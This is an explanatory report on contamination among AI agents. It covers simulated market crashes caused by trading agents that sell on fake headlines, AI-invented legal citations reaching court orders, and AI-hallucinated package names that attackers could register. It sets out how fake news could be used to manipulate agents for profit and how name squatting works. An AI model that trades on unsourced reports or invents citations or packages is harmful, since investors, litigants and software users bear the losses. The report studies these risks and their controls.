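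A second model asked to review the first one's answer starts from that answer and adds no separate evidence. *The Invisible Handshake*, a commentary from United Nations University, warns that this common practice creates an "illusion of independent validation". To get an independent second opinion, a user can give the other model the original question and different sources, and show it the first answer only after it has given its own.

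## Why are financial markets especially exposed?

In a market, one agent's action becomes an input to every other agent, even if the first agent publishes nothing. Suppose an agent sells 300 shares in a thinly traded company and the price slips from $100 to $99.90. Other agents that follow the company read the new price within seconds. Any agent that treats a falling price as a reason to sell will sell too, which lowers the price again. This happens even though the price is accurate and nobody has compromised any of the agents.

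Market losses also happen fast and are hard to undo. Somebody can correct a wrong note in a shared memory, but an investor whose agent sold at $91 can't cancel the sale when the price returns to $100. Many agents read the same news, too. Wang and Saxena observe that people who build trading agents with little programming tend to rely on the same few free data sources, so one bad item can reach many agents at once. They cite a report that one US broker, Robinhood, had more than 150,000 accounts for trading agents by September 2026.

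### False reports, correlated reactions and price loops

Three mechanisms can push a share's price away from what the share is worth. A false report misleads agents about the company. In a correlated reaction, many agents make the same trade at once because they read the same input, which may be true or false. In a price loop, agents trade in response to price changes that other agents' trades caused.

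The mechanisms often occur together but need different remedies. Checking the news can keep agents from trading on a false report, but it can't keep many of them from selling at once on a true one. Any large sale can also start a loop in which price changes trigger more trades.

Two crashes from before language-model agents began in different ways. In 2013, somebody hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted false news, which erased $136 billion of market value within minutes. Wang and Saxena attribute the fall to automated systems that acted on a single unverified headline. The flash crash of May 2010 began without a false report, during a large selling program, and buyers became harder to find as prices grew more volatile. The market fell by about 9%, briefly losing nearly $1 trillion in value, and recovered within the hour.

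The simple model of accumulation also describes a price loop. Let g be the further fall, in percentage points, that agents' selling causes for each point the price has just fallen. If nothing else disturbs the market:

total fall = first fall / (1 − g)

Suppose each 1% fall in a share's price leads agents to sell enough to lower it by another g%. A first fall of 2% then grows to 4% in total if g is 0.5, and to 10% if g is 0.8. If g is 1 or more, the price stops falling only when the agents run out of shares or other buyers step in. Agents that buy when the price falls make g negative, which stabilises the price. The forecasters in Begin and colleagues' prediction market followed a stabilising rule of this kind. Each bet on an outcome only if its confidence in that outcome exceeded the current price, so a rising price discouraged further buying.

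### How three models reacted to fake news

Wang and Saxena tested all three mechanisms. They first reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found that none described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven of the designs came with code, and none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

They then measured how three models trade: OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash. Each model received 108 descriptions of a market, three times each, and had to choose each time whether to buy, sell or hold. In every description, the model owned 300 shares that it had either just bought or already lost 3% on, and the price had changed by between −6% and +6% over the previous five minutes. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US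 market regulator, was investigating the company's accounts.

In a second test, the models received four hoaxes that had moved real markets. One was a fake press release from 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. The table shows how often each model sold.

| Fake news | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC investigation (invented for the test) | 77% | 100% | 100% |
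| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold on the SEC report, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Selling may be a reasonable response to a fraud investigation, but the models had only one unsourced report of it. Luna was more careful about the tweet and the Pentagon report. It held its shares in 318 of 324 cases, and in 307 of them it wrote that the news needed confirmation.

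Gemini appeared sceptical of one hoax largely because it recognised it from its training data, which would not include a new hoax. The original 2013 tweet named Barack Obama. With his name included, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. When Wang and Saxena replaced the name with "the President", as in the table, Gemini sold in 96% of cases.

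Without any news, the models behaved very differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold 89% of the time when the price had fallen 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money. These differences determine whether a model can drive a price loop.

### From individual sales to a crash

Wang and Saxena put agents that follow these measured decisions into a simulated market for one share, which is always worth $100. Value traders buy whenever the price is below $100, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of the gap, and sell when it is above. Each second, the price changes by:

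price change = impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

Impact is how far trading one share moves the price. It starts at $0.0004 and can rise to five times that when the price becomes volatile. Each agent holds 300 shares for one investor and makes a decision every 240 seconds, about as long as TradingAgents, a published design, took to make one. When an agent sells, it sells its whole position in one order.

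The speed of selling matters more here than the amount. Under steady selling, the price falls until value traders buy shares as fast as others sell them, which happens when the gap between price and value, in dollars, equals the number of shares sold per second divided by 80. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, which gives a gap of $2.50. The simulated fall was 2.6%. If 400 agents sell almost as many shares within four minutes, they sell about 467 a second, and the gap is about $5.80. The deepest simulated fall was larger, averaging 9.6%, presumably because some orders arrived in bunches.

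In runs without agents, the fake SEC report lowered the price by only 0.1%. With agents that followed DeepSeek's decisions, it caused a flash crash (a fall of at least 5%) in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300 or more. Luna's and Gemini's agents produced similar results. In runs with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price recovered within minutes, but by then the agents had sold 63% of their investors' shares at least 5% below their value. An attacker who had bet on a fall before posting the report would have made money without compromising any agent.

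True news also made the agents overreact. When the share's value fell by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. Their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who had held their shares.

To study price loops, Wang and Saxena removed the news and had an outside trader sell shares instead. One selling program lowered the price by 2.6% without agents, but caused a flash crash in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents. A larger program, modelled on the 2010 flash crash, lowered the price by 9.2% without agents, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 23.7% with 800. Luna's agents could start a crash after a headline, but they had no effect on either of these falls because they ignored price changes.

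### What stopped the simulated crashes

Wang and Saxena tested three controls. The first is a halt, in which a simple program bypasses the model and freezes an agent's new orders for ten minutes if the price falls by more than three times its normal variation within a minute. The second sets hard loss limits, which cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. The third, confirmation by a second source, prevents an agent from acting on a headline that only one source reports. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

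| Control | Fake headline | Small selling program | Large selling program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt that bypasses the model | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Confirmation by a second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Requiring confirmation from a second source stops the agents from reacting to the fake headline, but it does nothing about the selling programs, because in that case the agents are reacting to real prices. The headline result is also nearly guaranteed, since the simulation gives the fake report no second source. In practice, a second outlet might copy the first and appear to confirm it. When the check failed for a random half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Checking where a report was published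 might not help either. The real hoaxes came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so their source labels would probably have looked genuine.

The halt worked against all three shocks because it responds to the price, whatever caused the fall. It also caused some false alarms, because the agents' own trades can move the price enough to trigger it. In an hour without any shock, it stopped trading an average of 0.6 times among 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times among 400 Gemini agents. Raising the threshold from three to five times the normal variation reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

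Hard loss limits prevented the agents from deepening the large crash, but 6% of runs with the fake headline still ended in a flash crash. The agents sold on the news before any of them had lost enough to reach the limit.

What happens when an agent reaches its limit also matters. A stop-loss, a common way to limit losses, automatically sells a position once the price falls far enough. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit with a stop-loss at the same 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first automatic sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' stop-losses, and those sales triggered more. A stop-loss protects one investor if the others don't sell, but here the automatic sales and falling prices sustained each other without needing a language model.

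### Why the exchange's pause missed the headline crashes

US exchanges already pause trading when a large company's share price moves too fast. In Wang and Saxena's version of this rule, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The fake headline did not trigger a pause in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents.

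The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The average over the last five minutes is then $96.80, and the lower limit is 5% below that, at $91.96. The price has fallen 8% without reaching the limit. If it had dropped to $92 at once, it would have hit the limit at about $95.

With 400 DeepSeek agents, the pause rule reduced the average fall caused by the headline from 9.6% to 8.2%. The rule helped more against the large selling program, where it paused trading about twice per run and reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%. That was still more than the 9.2% fall in the market without agents or pauses.

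### How realistic is the simulated market?

The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends heavily on how many shares people normally trade. In this market, selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, as it might for a thinly traded company. Wang and Saxena also simulated markets up to ten times deeper, where the same sale moved the price less, and the number of agents needed for a crash grew roughly in proportion to depth. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. That is about 1% of the agent accounts reported at Robinhood, but all 1,500 would have to own the same share, read the same headline and follow the same model's decisions.

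The agents are also much simpler than real ones. Each follows a table of probabilities based on nine answers per market situation, and some results changed a lot with different samples of those answers. With 800 Gemini agents, the small selling program caused a crash in 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the sample. The headline's effect was more stable. It also held when Luna made each decision live, using prices that its own agents had moved, and the headline crashed the market in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and all 5 runs with 400.

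Spreading out the sales made crashes less likely. When agents decided at different intervals, from 60 to 600 seconds, the market crashed in 13% of runs with 400 agents and 97% with 600. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented all crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. Varying the agents helped less reliably. With a mixture of all three models, 200 agents still crashed the market in 92% of runs. Giving 200 DeepSeek agents five different investor personalities reduced the crash rate to 4%, but 400 such agents crashed the market in every run.

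Faster decisions made the price feedback loop worse. When 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the large selling program lowered the price by 35.9%. The faster agents could react to price falls that other agents had just caused.

The simulated crash may be milder than a real one, because the value traders always know that the share is worth $100 and keep buying throughout. Real buyers might wait to find out whether the SEC report was true. On the other hand, a widely followed company would have many more buyers, and most of its investors would not be using agents. The experiment shows how agents could cause a crash and which controls interrupt it, but not how likely a crash is.

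### Do AI traders herd more than people?

A second simulation shows that agents can stabilise a market or disrupt it, depending on what they read. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) replaced traders who bought and sold at random with agents that saw a noisy estimate of a share's fair value. When the agents also received varied, harmless market commentary, the price stayed closer to fair value than it did with random traders, and every trade the agents made pushed the price towards fair value.

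Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate of fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When every market participant except the price-setting dealer was an agent, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time. But the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures whether agents follow instructions. Each condition was run only three times.

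In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable models traded more alike, even after accounting for the gap between price and fair value. Their figures imply, by the formula for the effective number of sources, that any number of such models would count as no more than about two independent ones. However, the trend with capability is based on only seven models, and some of the similarity may come from sensible responses to the same information. The test also varied recent price trends and analysts' opinions, and any common reaction to those counted as correlated behaviour.

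Other experiments suggest that AI traders herd less than people. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used four language models to repeat a laboratory study originally run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value and could see what earlier traders had done. The models' decisions followed their private clues 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Information cascades accounted for 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models ignored their clues, they traded against the crowd.

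These results are compatible with the simulated crashes. Hansen and Lee define herding narrowly, as ignoring one's own information to follow others, and they leave out the risk that many traders use the same model. Their traders also received separate clues, so decisions based on those clues were partly independent. If all agents see only the same headline, they may all sell even if they ignore each other. Luna's agents, for example, never followed the price but crashed the market after the SEC report.

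The models that Hansen and Lee tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, are also old by now. Their behaviour changed with the instructions too. When the researchers explained how to maximise profit, the models took more account of other people's trades but remained reluctant to follow the crowd.

Whether agents form price bubbles depends on the model. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that agents usually kept prices near fair value and rarely produced the booms and crashes common in human experiments. The agents' final portfolios were more alike than people's, so fewer bubbles did not mean more varied strategies. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that some models formed bubbles, in which their agents partly converged on the same wrong strategy, much as people do. These models' squared prediction errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than those of models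 that formed no bubbles.

*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) describes another set of laboratory markets, in which each agent's decision affected the market that the others faced. According to Hansen and Lee, the agents' expectations were not strictly rational but varied less than people's. When traders' expectations vary less, the market can stay calm while the shared expectation is right, but fewer traders will take the other side when it is wrong.

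### What have regulators said?

The Bank of England has repeatedly described correlated trading by AI as a future risk. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* summarises a policy paper in which the Bank warned that firms with similar models and data might take similar positions and amplify a shock. The Bank also suggested in the paper that more personalised investment strategies could reduce herding. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

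Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, largely repeated this view in April 2026. She wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks could grow rapidly. In a speech that June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she warned that agents with similar responses could amplify volatility in a crisis, and asked whether markets might need new circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across the market.

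The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) says that trading firms mainly use more autonomous AI for research, coding and other lower-risk tasks, not for fully autonomous trading. This is reassuring about firms, but it is little evidence about retail investors, whose agents Wang and Saxena simulate.

The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, to learn more about how agents would behave. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will observe language-model agents managing portfolios in a simulated market. The BIS plans to look for causes of correlated behaviour, test how the agents amplify stress and compare them with agents that follow fixed rules.

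The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, similarly warned in 2024 that widespread use of AI could make firms' models more alike and markets more correlated, as Hansen and Lee note. It followed this in October 2025 with a report, listed in Breeden's letter, on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities. In June 2026, it began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly.

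Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC's chair in June 2026 with 13 questions about AI trading agents, according to Wang and Saxena. The letter asked about correlated decisions and herding. An SEC rule already requires brokers with direct market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. These limits could stop one agent from placing an enormous order, but probably not hundreds of agents from each selling 300 shares that their investors already own.

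### Has this caused a real crash?

Neither Wang and Saxena nor the Bank of England reports a real crash caused by language-model agents reacting to one another. The 2010 and 2013 crashes are only precedents, because the automated systems involved were not language-model agents. In 2010, the market fell sharply and recovered within an hour without any false news. In 2013, automated systems reacted together to a false report in a tweet.

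A crash of this kind might also be hard to recognise. From the outside, 400 agents selling on the same headline could look like 400 worried investors. Investigators would need to know which orders came from agents, whom each agent was trading for and what it had read. According to Wang and Saxena, identifying agents across firms is an unsolved problem.

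## Why are courts and legal research especially exposed?

Courts decide new cases partly by following earlier decisions, so lawyers cite those decisions to support their arguments. A judge who accepts an argument may repeat its citations in an order, and later lawyers can cite that order in turn. An error can therefore enter the body of official decisions, which is the external anchor people use to check legal claims. By contrast, when agent A misreported a company's debt, the annual report remained correct.

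Suppose a chatbot invents a case, *Smith v. Jones*, in which a court supposedly allowed landlords to give notice by text message. Anyone who looks up the case will find nothing. But if a judge relies on it to rule that a text message is enough, another lawyer can cite that ruling without mentioning *Smith v. Jones*, and looking up the ruling will confirm that it exists. An appeal may correct the ruling, but that can take years, and people act on it in the meantime.

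### From a chatbot to the official record and back

To complete a feedback loop, an invented or misstated case has to pass through five steps.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model invents or misstates a case | Documented in court decisions and in tests of research tools |
| A lawyer, or a person without one, files it in court | Documented in more than 2,000 decisions |
| A court order repeats it | Documented in a handful of US orders |
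| A legal database indexes it | Documented in 2023, when two databases corrected the problem within days |
| Another AI tool retrieves it and presents it as law | Conjectured |

An invented case can enter a database even when the judge recognises it as fake. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of court decisions, the lawyers stood by the cases when the court questioned them. They submitted copies of the decisions as confirmation, but ChatGPT had written those too.

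In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He attached one of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion, watermarked with a warning not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two major US legal research platforms, then loaded the full text of *Varghese* and added hyperlinks to other fake cases. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with an image of the fake decision and added disclaimers.

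Both platforms now place a warning above any decision that discusses invented citations. They try not to link those citations, but they have occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation number. By June 2026, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, the best-known invented case, and it did so in a decision disciplining a lawyer. *Varghese* has therefore not spread as law, although its fame makes it unusually easy to recognise.

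The step where a fake citation returns to an AI tool has the weakest evidence in the loop. A tool that retrieves a passage from the middle of a decision, as in the general retrieval loop, might pass on a fake citation without the warning at the top of the page, but no published case appears to show this happening. In a 2026 English case that comes close, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The Guardian, as quoted in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. This would complete the loop if the AI found the case on a page that another model wrote, but the AI may have invented it.

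### How many cases have courts found?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had 1,455 decisions in his database on 17 May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. He added about five a day between those dates, though some may have been older decisions he had only just found. A UK tracker, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October.

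Charlotin includes a decision in his database if the court discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. He makes exceptions for some decisions where AI use remained unconfirmed, and he asks readers to report cases he has missed. The database leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that a court ignored. It also includes warnings, so it is not a count of punishments.

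Vaquill AI analysed the US entries and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The court did not identify the AI tool in 466 of the 587. Nobody knows how many filings relied on AI without causing a problem, so we can't tell from these counts whether the tools became less reliable. Wider use or closer checking could also explain the rise.

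### When the error is in the court's own order

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, invented cases passed from a lawyer's filing into a court order. Nimat Shahid asked a Georgia court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before notifying her by publication. Her husband's lawyer opposed the request and cited two cases that don't exist. The trial court then rejected her request in an order that relied on the same two cases. The lawyer appears to have drafted that order.

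In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Shahid told the Georgia Court of Appeals that the trial court's order cited fake cases. The opposing lawyer's reply ignored the point and contained 15 citations, of which 11 were either invented or irrelevant. One of the invented cases was cited to support a request that Shahid pay the lawyer's fees. Judge Watkins (2025), writing for the court, cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allowed. The court suspected that AI had produced the citations but made no finding about who or what had put them in the order.

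The order's official status gave it some protection. Appeals courts presume that trial courts follow the law, and they normally can't review a trial court's findings about the evidence without a transcript of the hearing, which Shahid had not supplied. Watkins held that the fake cases overcame the presumption because the defect was visible in the order itself. If the order had cited a real case but misstated its holding (the legal rule the court applied to reach its decision), the error would have been much harder to spot that way.

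On 30 June 2025, Judge Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix in an opinion that contained errors. CorMedix's lawyers wrote to the court about them, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, published part of the letter. In three of the cited cases, courts had granted motions to dismiss that the opinion described as denied. The opinion also contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. Neals later told the federal courts' administrative office that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research.

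Neals withdrew the opinion after 23 days, but shareholders suing Outlook Therapeutics had already cited it to oppose a motion to dismiss their lawsuit. They stopped relying on it after Outlook's lawyers described its errors, according to Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed*. This is the clearest documented example of an order with AI errors being reused in a new filing. Checking whether the opinion existed would not have helped the shareholders, because a federal judge had issued it. Neals published a corrected opinion in August that again allowed the CorMedix lawsuit to continue, as Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* notes, so the errors don't seem to have determined the result.

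In July 2025, a federal judge in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law that restricted teaching about diversity in public schools. His order named people and organisations that were not parties to the case, misquoted the law and referred to statements by four people who appeared nowhere in the case, as Senator Charles Grassley (2025) wrote to him. Judge Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity and that the court had posted an early draft by mistake. He replaced the order after three days and removed the original from public view, partly so that nobody would cite it in future cases. A copy survives as an exhibit to a later motion.

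The consequences continued for over a year. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled a preliminary injunction in the Mississippi case and reassigned the case to a different judge. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that decision and describes an Oklahoma judge who admitted using ChatGPT for an order that cited two nonexistent cases. Elletson's *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* (2026) reports that in June 2026 another Georgia appeals panel overturned an order that cited at least one invented case.

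Orders like these are rare compared with faulty filings. In *Shahid*, CorMedix and the Mississippi case, the losing side raised the errors. It had a strong reason to check the court's citations, and the winning side had little reason to question them. An order that nobody appeals may therefore never be checked as closely.

### Haber's argument about invisible errors

Legal scholar Eldar Haber argues in *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, a 2026 article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, that many such errors go unnoticed. He uses "contamination" to mean that AI errors enter professional knowledge and gain authority as people cite, reuse and build on them. This is broader than contamination between agents, because it does not require another AI system to take in the errors. He calls the process the Invisible Ripple Effect because, in his view, the errors eventually become indistinguishable from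 legitimate knowledge.

Haber distinguishes trust in a polished AI answer from an information cascade, in which people follow others' choices, because a lawyer who trusts the answer may be the first person to accept it. He also argues that AI errors are more uniform than human ones. If one model gives the same fake precedent to lawyers at several firms, the repetition can look like independent agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, which offers some support for his argument. But the test was multiple-choice, which leaves fewer ways to be wrong than an open question.

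His evidence is strongest on how often errors enter the system. He searched federal decisions from 1980 to 2022 and found none in which a court punished a lawyer under Rule 11, a federal rule on filings, for citing nonexistent cases. After ChatGPT appeared, such citations became a regular problem. But his search required "citation" and "nonexistent" in the same sentence and a mention of Rule 11, so it would have missed a decision that used only the word "fictitious". He also presents 979 entries from Charlotin's database as filings by attorneys, when most entries involve people without a lawyer.

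The evidence that these errors then become accepted law is much weaker. Haber lists invented references in government reports and scientific articles, but most of his examples are errors that somebody caught. He concedes that this makes the effect hard to prove and argues that a lack of known examples doesn't mean that none exist. That is fair, but it doesn't show how common such cases are. The CorMedix opinion's brief use in another lawsuit slightly supports his argument, though the history of *Varghese* slightly weakens it.

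Haber proposes intervening at five stages: prevention (preventing flawed outputs), containment (intercepting them before people adopt them), control (managing how professionals use AI), mitigation (correcting decisions that relied on false information) and resilience (preparing institutions for new risks). He offers these as adaptable principles. He thinks existing laws such as the EU's AI Act focus too much on institutions and overlook individual professionals who use a chatbot at work.

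His emphasis on stopping the spread makes sense even if hidden errors turn out to be rare. When a court withdraws an opinion, somebody still has to find the filings that cited it. The Outlook shareholders' opponents had a reason to look for them, but a lawyer who had saved the opinion for later might not hear of the withdrawal.

### Aren't citations easy to check?

Law has better defences against invented sources than most fields. Official decisions have names, dates and citation numbers, and the other side in a lawsuit has a reason to look them up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that anyone can catch many AI mistakes by looking up the decisions. She writes for Free Law Project, which builds free tools for doing so.

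How much work a check takes depends on the error.

| Error | Simplest check that would expose it |
|---|---|
| An invented case with an invented citation number | Look up the number |
| An invented case with a real case's citation number | Look up the number and compare the names |
| An invented quotation from a real case | Search the text of the decision |
| A misstated outcome or holding of a real case | Read the relevant parts of the decision |

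A program can do most of the checking for invented cases and quotations. Detecting a misstated holding requires judgement, because a sentence may be accurate on its own but misleading in context. For example, a court might describe the losing side's argument before rejecting it, and a careless summary could present that argument as the ruling.

Misstatements already make up a large share of the known errors in court filings. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 documented errors. Invented cases made up 53%, misrepresented cases 26% and false quotations 20%. A check that only confirmed whether each case existed would miss nearly half of these errors.

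The real share of misrepresented cases is probably higher, because courts are more likely to notice a case that doesn't exist. Suppose courts catch 80% of invented cases but only 20% of misrepresented ones. If they caught 53 invented cases and 26 misrepresented ones, the actual totals would be about 66 and 130. Misrepresented cases would then be about twice as common as invented ones, the opposite of what the published figures show. These catch rates are hypothetical, because nobody has measured the real ones.

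Research tools that retrieve real decisions don't remove the problem. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and others that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses from leading legal research tools. If each answer had an independent 17% chance of containing a hallucination, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84% chance of receiving at least one. The tools have probably changed since the study, so current rates could be much lower, but they are not zero. In *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals case from April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that errors remain possible with tools from trusted legal companies.

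General-purpose models did much worse in an older test that Watkins cites, hallucinating at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. That test used ChatGPT 3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which are long out of date, and its questions differed from those in the 2025 study, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much retrieval helps.

### What do courts now require?

US federal courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for its citations, whichever tool produced them. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, but the opinion sets no minimum. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. The accuracy requirement matters because a lawyer can cite a real case and still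 describe it incorrectly.

Other courts rely more on existing rules and penalties. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers throughout its region to certify their use of AI but decided against it, according to Vaquill AI. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating." In June 2026, another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, suspended lawyers for six months in *Lnu v. Blanche*. It told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and to disclose its source.

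Deleting a fake citation isn't enough if the claim it supported stays in the filing. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a 2025 Oregon case, lawyers removed invented cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The court did not accept this as a correction and called it a cover-up. Removing the citations would also have made it harder for a reader to discover that the statements had no source.

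Judges have fewer formal requirements for their own use of AI. The federal judiciary's interim guidance, issued in July 2025, consists of general suggestions and allows courts to experiment with AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Neals banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions and added several levels of review. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and his staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it so the reviewer can check what the earlier court decided.

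## Why is cybersecurity especially exposed?

A security team that hears of a serious flaw in its software often has to install an update or switch off a service before anyone has fully checked the report. Attackers read the same announcement, so the team may have only hours to act, whereas a lawyer who doubts a citation usually has days to look it up.

Software also spreads by automatic reuse. One program may depend on hundreds of packages, pieces of code that other people publish for anyone to use. Developers of conventional software can choose and check them before release. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, explains that agents choose documents, packages and tools while they work, so nobody has checked those choices beforehand.

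In security, somebody often gains from a false report or an unsafe package, whereas most of the contamination in other fields doesn't require an attacker. An attacker can look for mistakes that agents already make and exploit them, without having to cause the first error.

### Reports that take longer to check than to write

The curl project maintains a free program that transfers data over the internet, and for years it paid rewards for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that over 15% of reports had once described a real vulnerability, but fewer than 5% did in 2025, when many were AI-generated. If each report takes an hour to check, the average time needed to find one real flaw rose from under 7 hours to over 20. Stenberg ended the rewards at the end of January 2026.

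A false report takes up a human reviewer's time even if the reviewer rejects it and it contaminates no other agent. That leaves less time to catch other errors, and less checking raises g, the carry-over in the simple model of accumulation.

False demonstrations can do more direct harm. In December 2025, the developers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, disclosed a flaw known as React2Shell that let outsiders run code on a server. Supposed demonstrations of the flaw soon appeared online, but Lachlan Davidson, who had reported it, warned that some were not genuine because they worked only on sites whose developers had deliberately exposed dangerous functions.

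A team could test an ordinary site with such a demonstration, see the demonstration fail, and wrongly conclude that the site was safe. If an agent built a scanning tool from the demonstration, many teams could make the same mistake. It isn't clear how many of the false demonstrations were AI-generated, or whether any agent used them to build a scanning tool.

### Package names that models invent

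A model that writes code sometimes calls for a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails, and the error message provides an external check on the mistake. But public package registries let almost anyone claim an unused name. Once someone claims it, the installation succeeds and the agent runs a stranger's code. As with legal citations, checking that the name exists then doesn't protect against the error.

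An attacker has to guess which names models will invent. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spracklen and others, which found that the same invented names recur across models and prompts. Commercial models invented about 5% of the packages they recommended, and open models about 22%. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions. The models tested are now well out of date, so current rates could be much lower.

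These figures describe correlated errors, but the case of react-codeshift comes closer to contamination. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido reported that this invented package name, apparently a blend of two real ones, appeared in a set of AI-generated instructions for coding agents. People had copied the instructions into more than 200 code repositories. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could, and then saw attempts to install it.

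One model's mistake had therefore reached other agents through a file they treated as instructions. But people did much of the copying, and the case doesn't show that agents wrote the name into new instructions, which would have completed the feedback loop.

### Unsafe instructions that pass between agents

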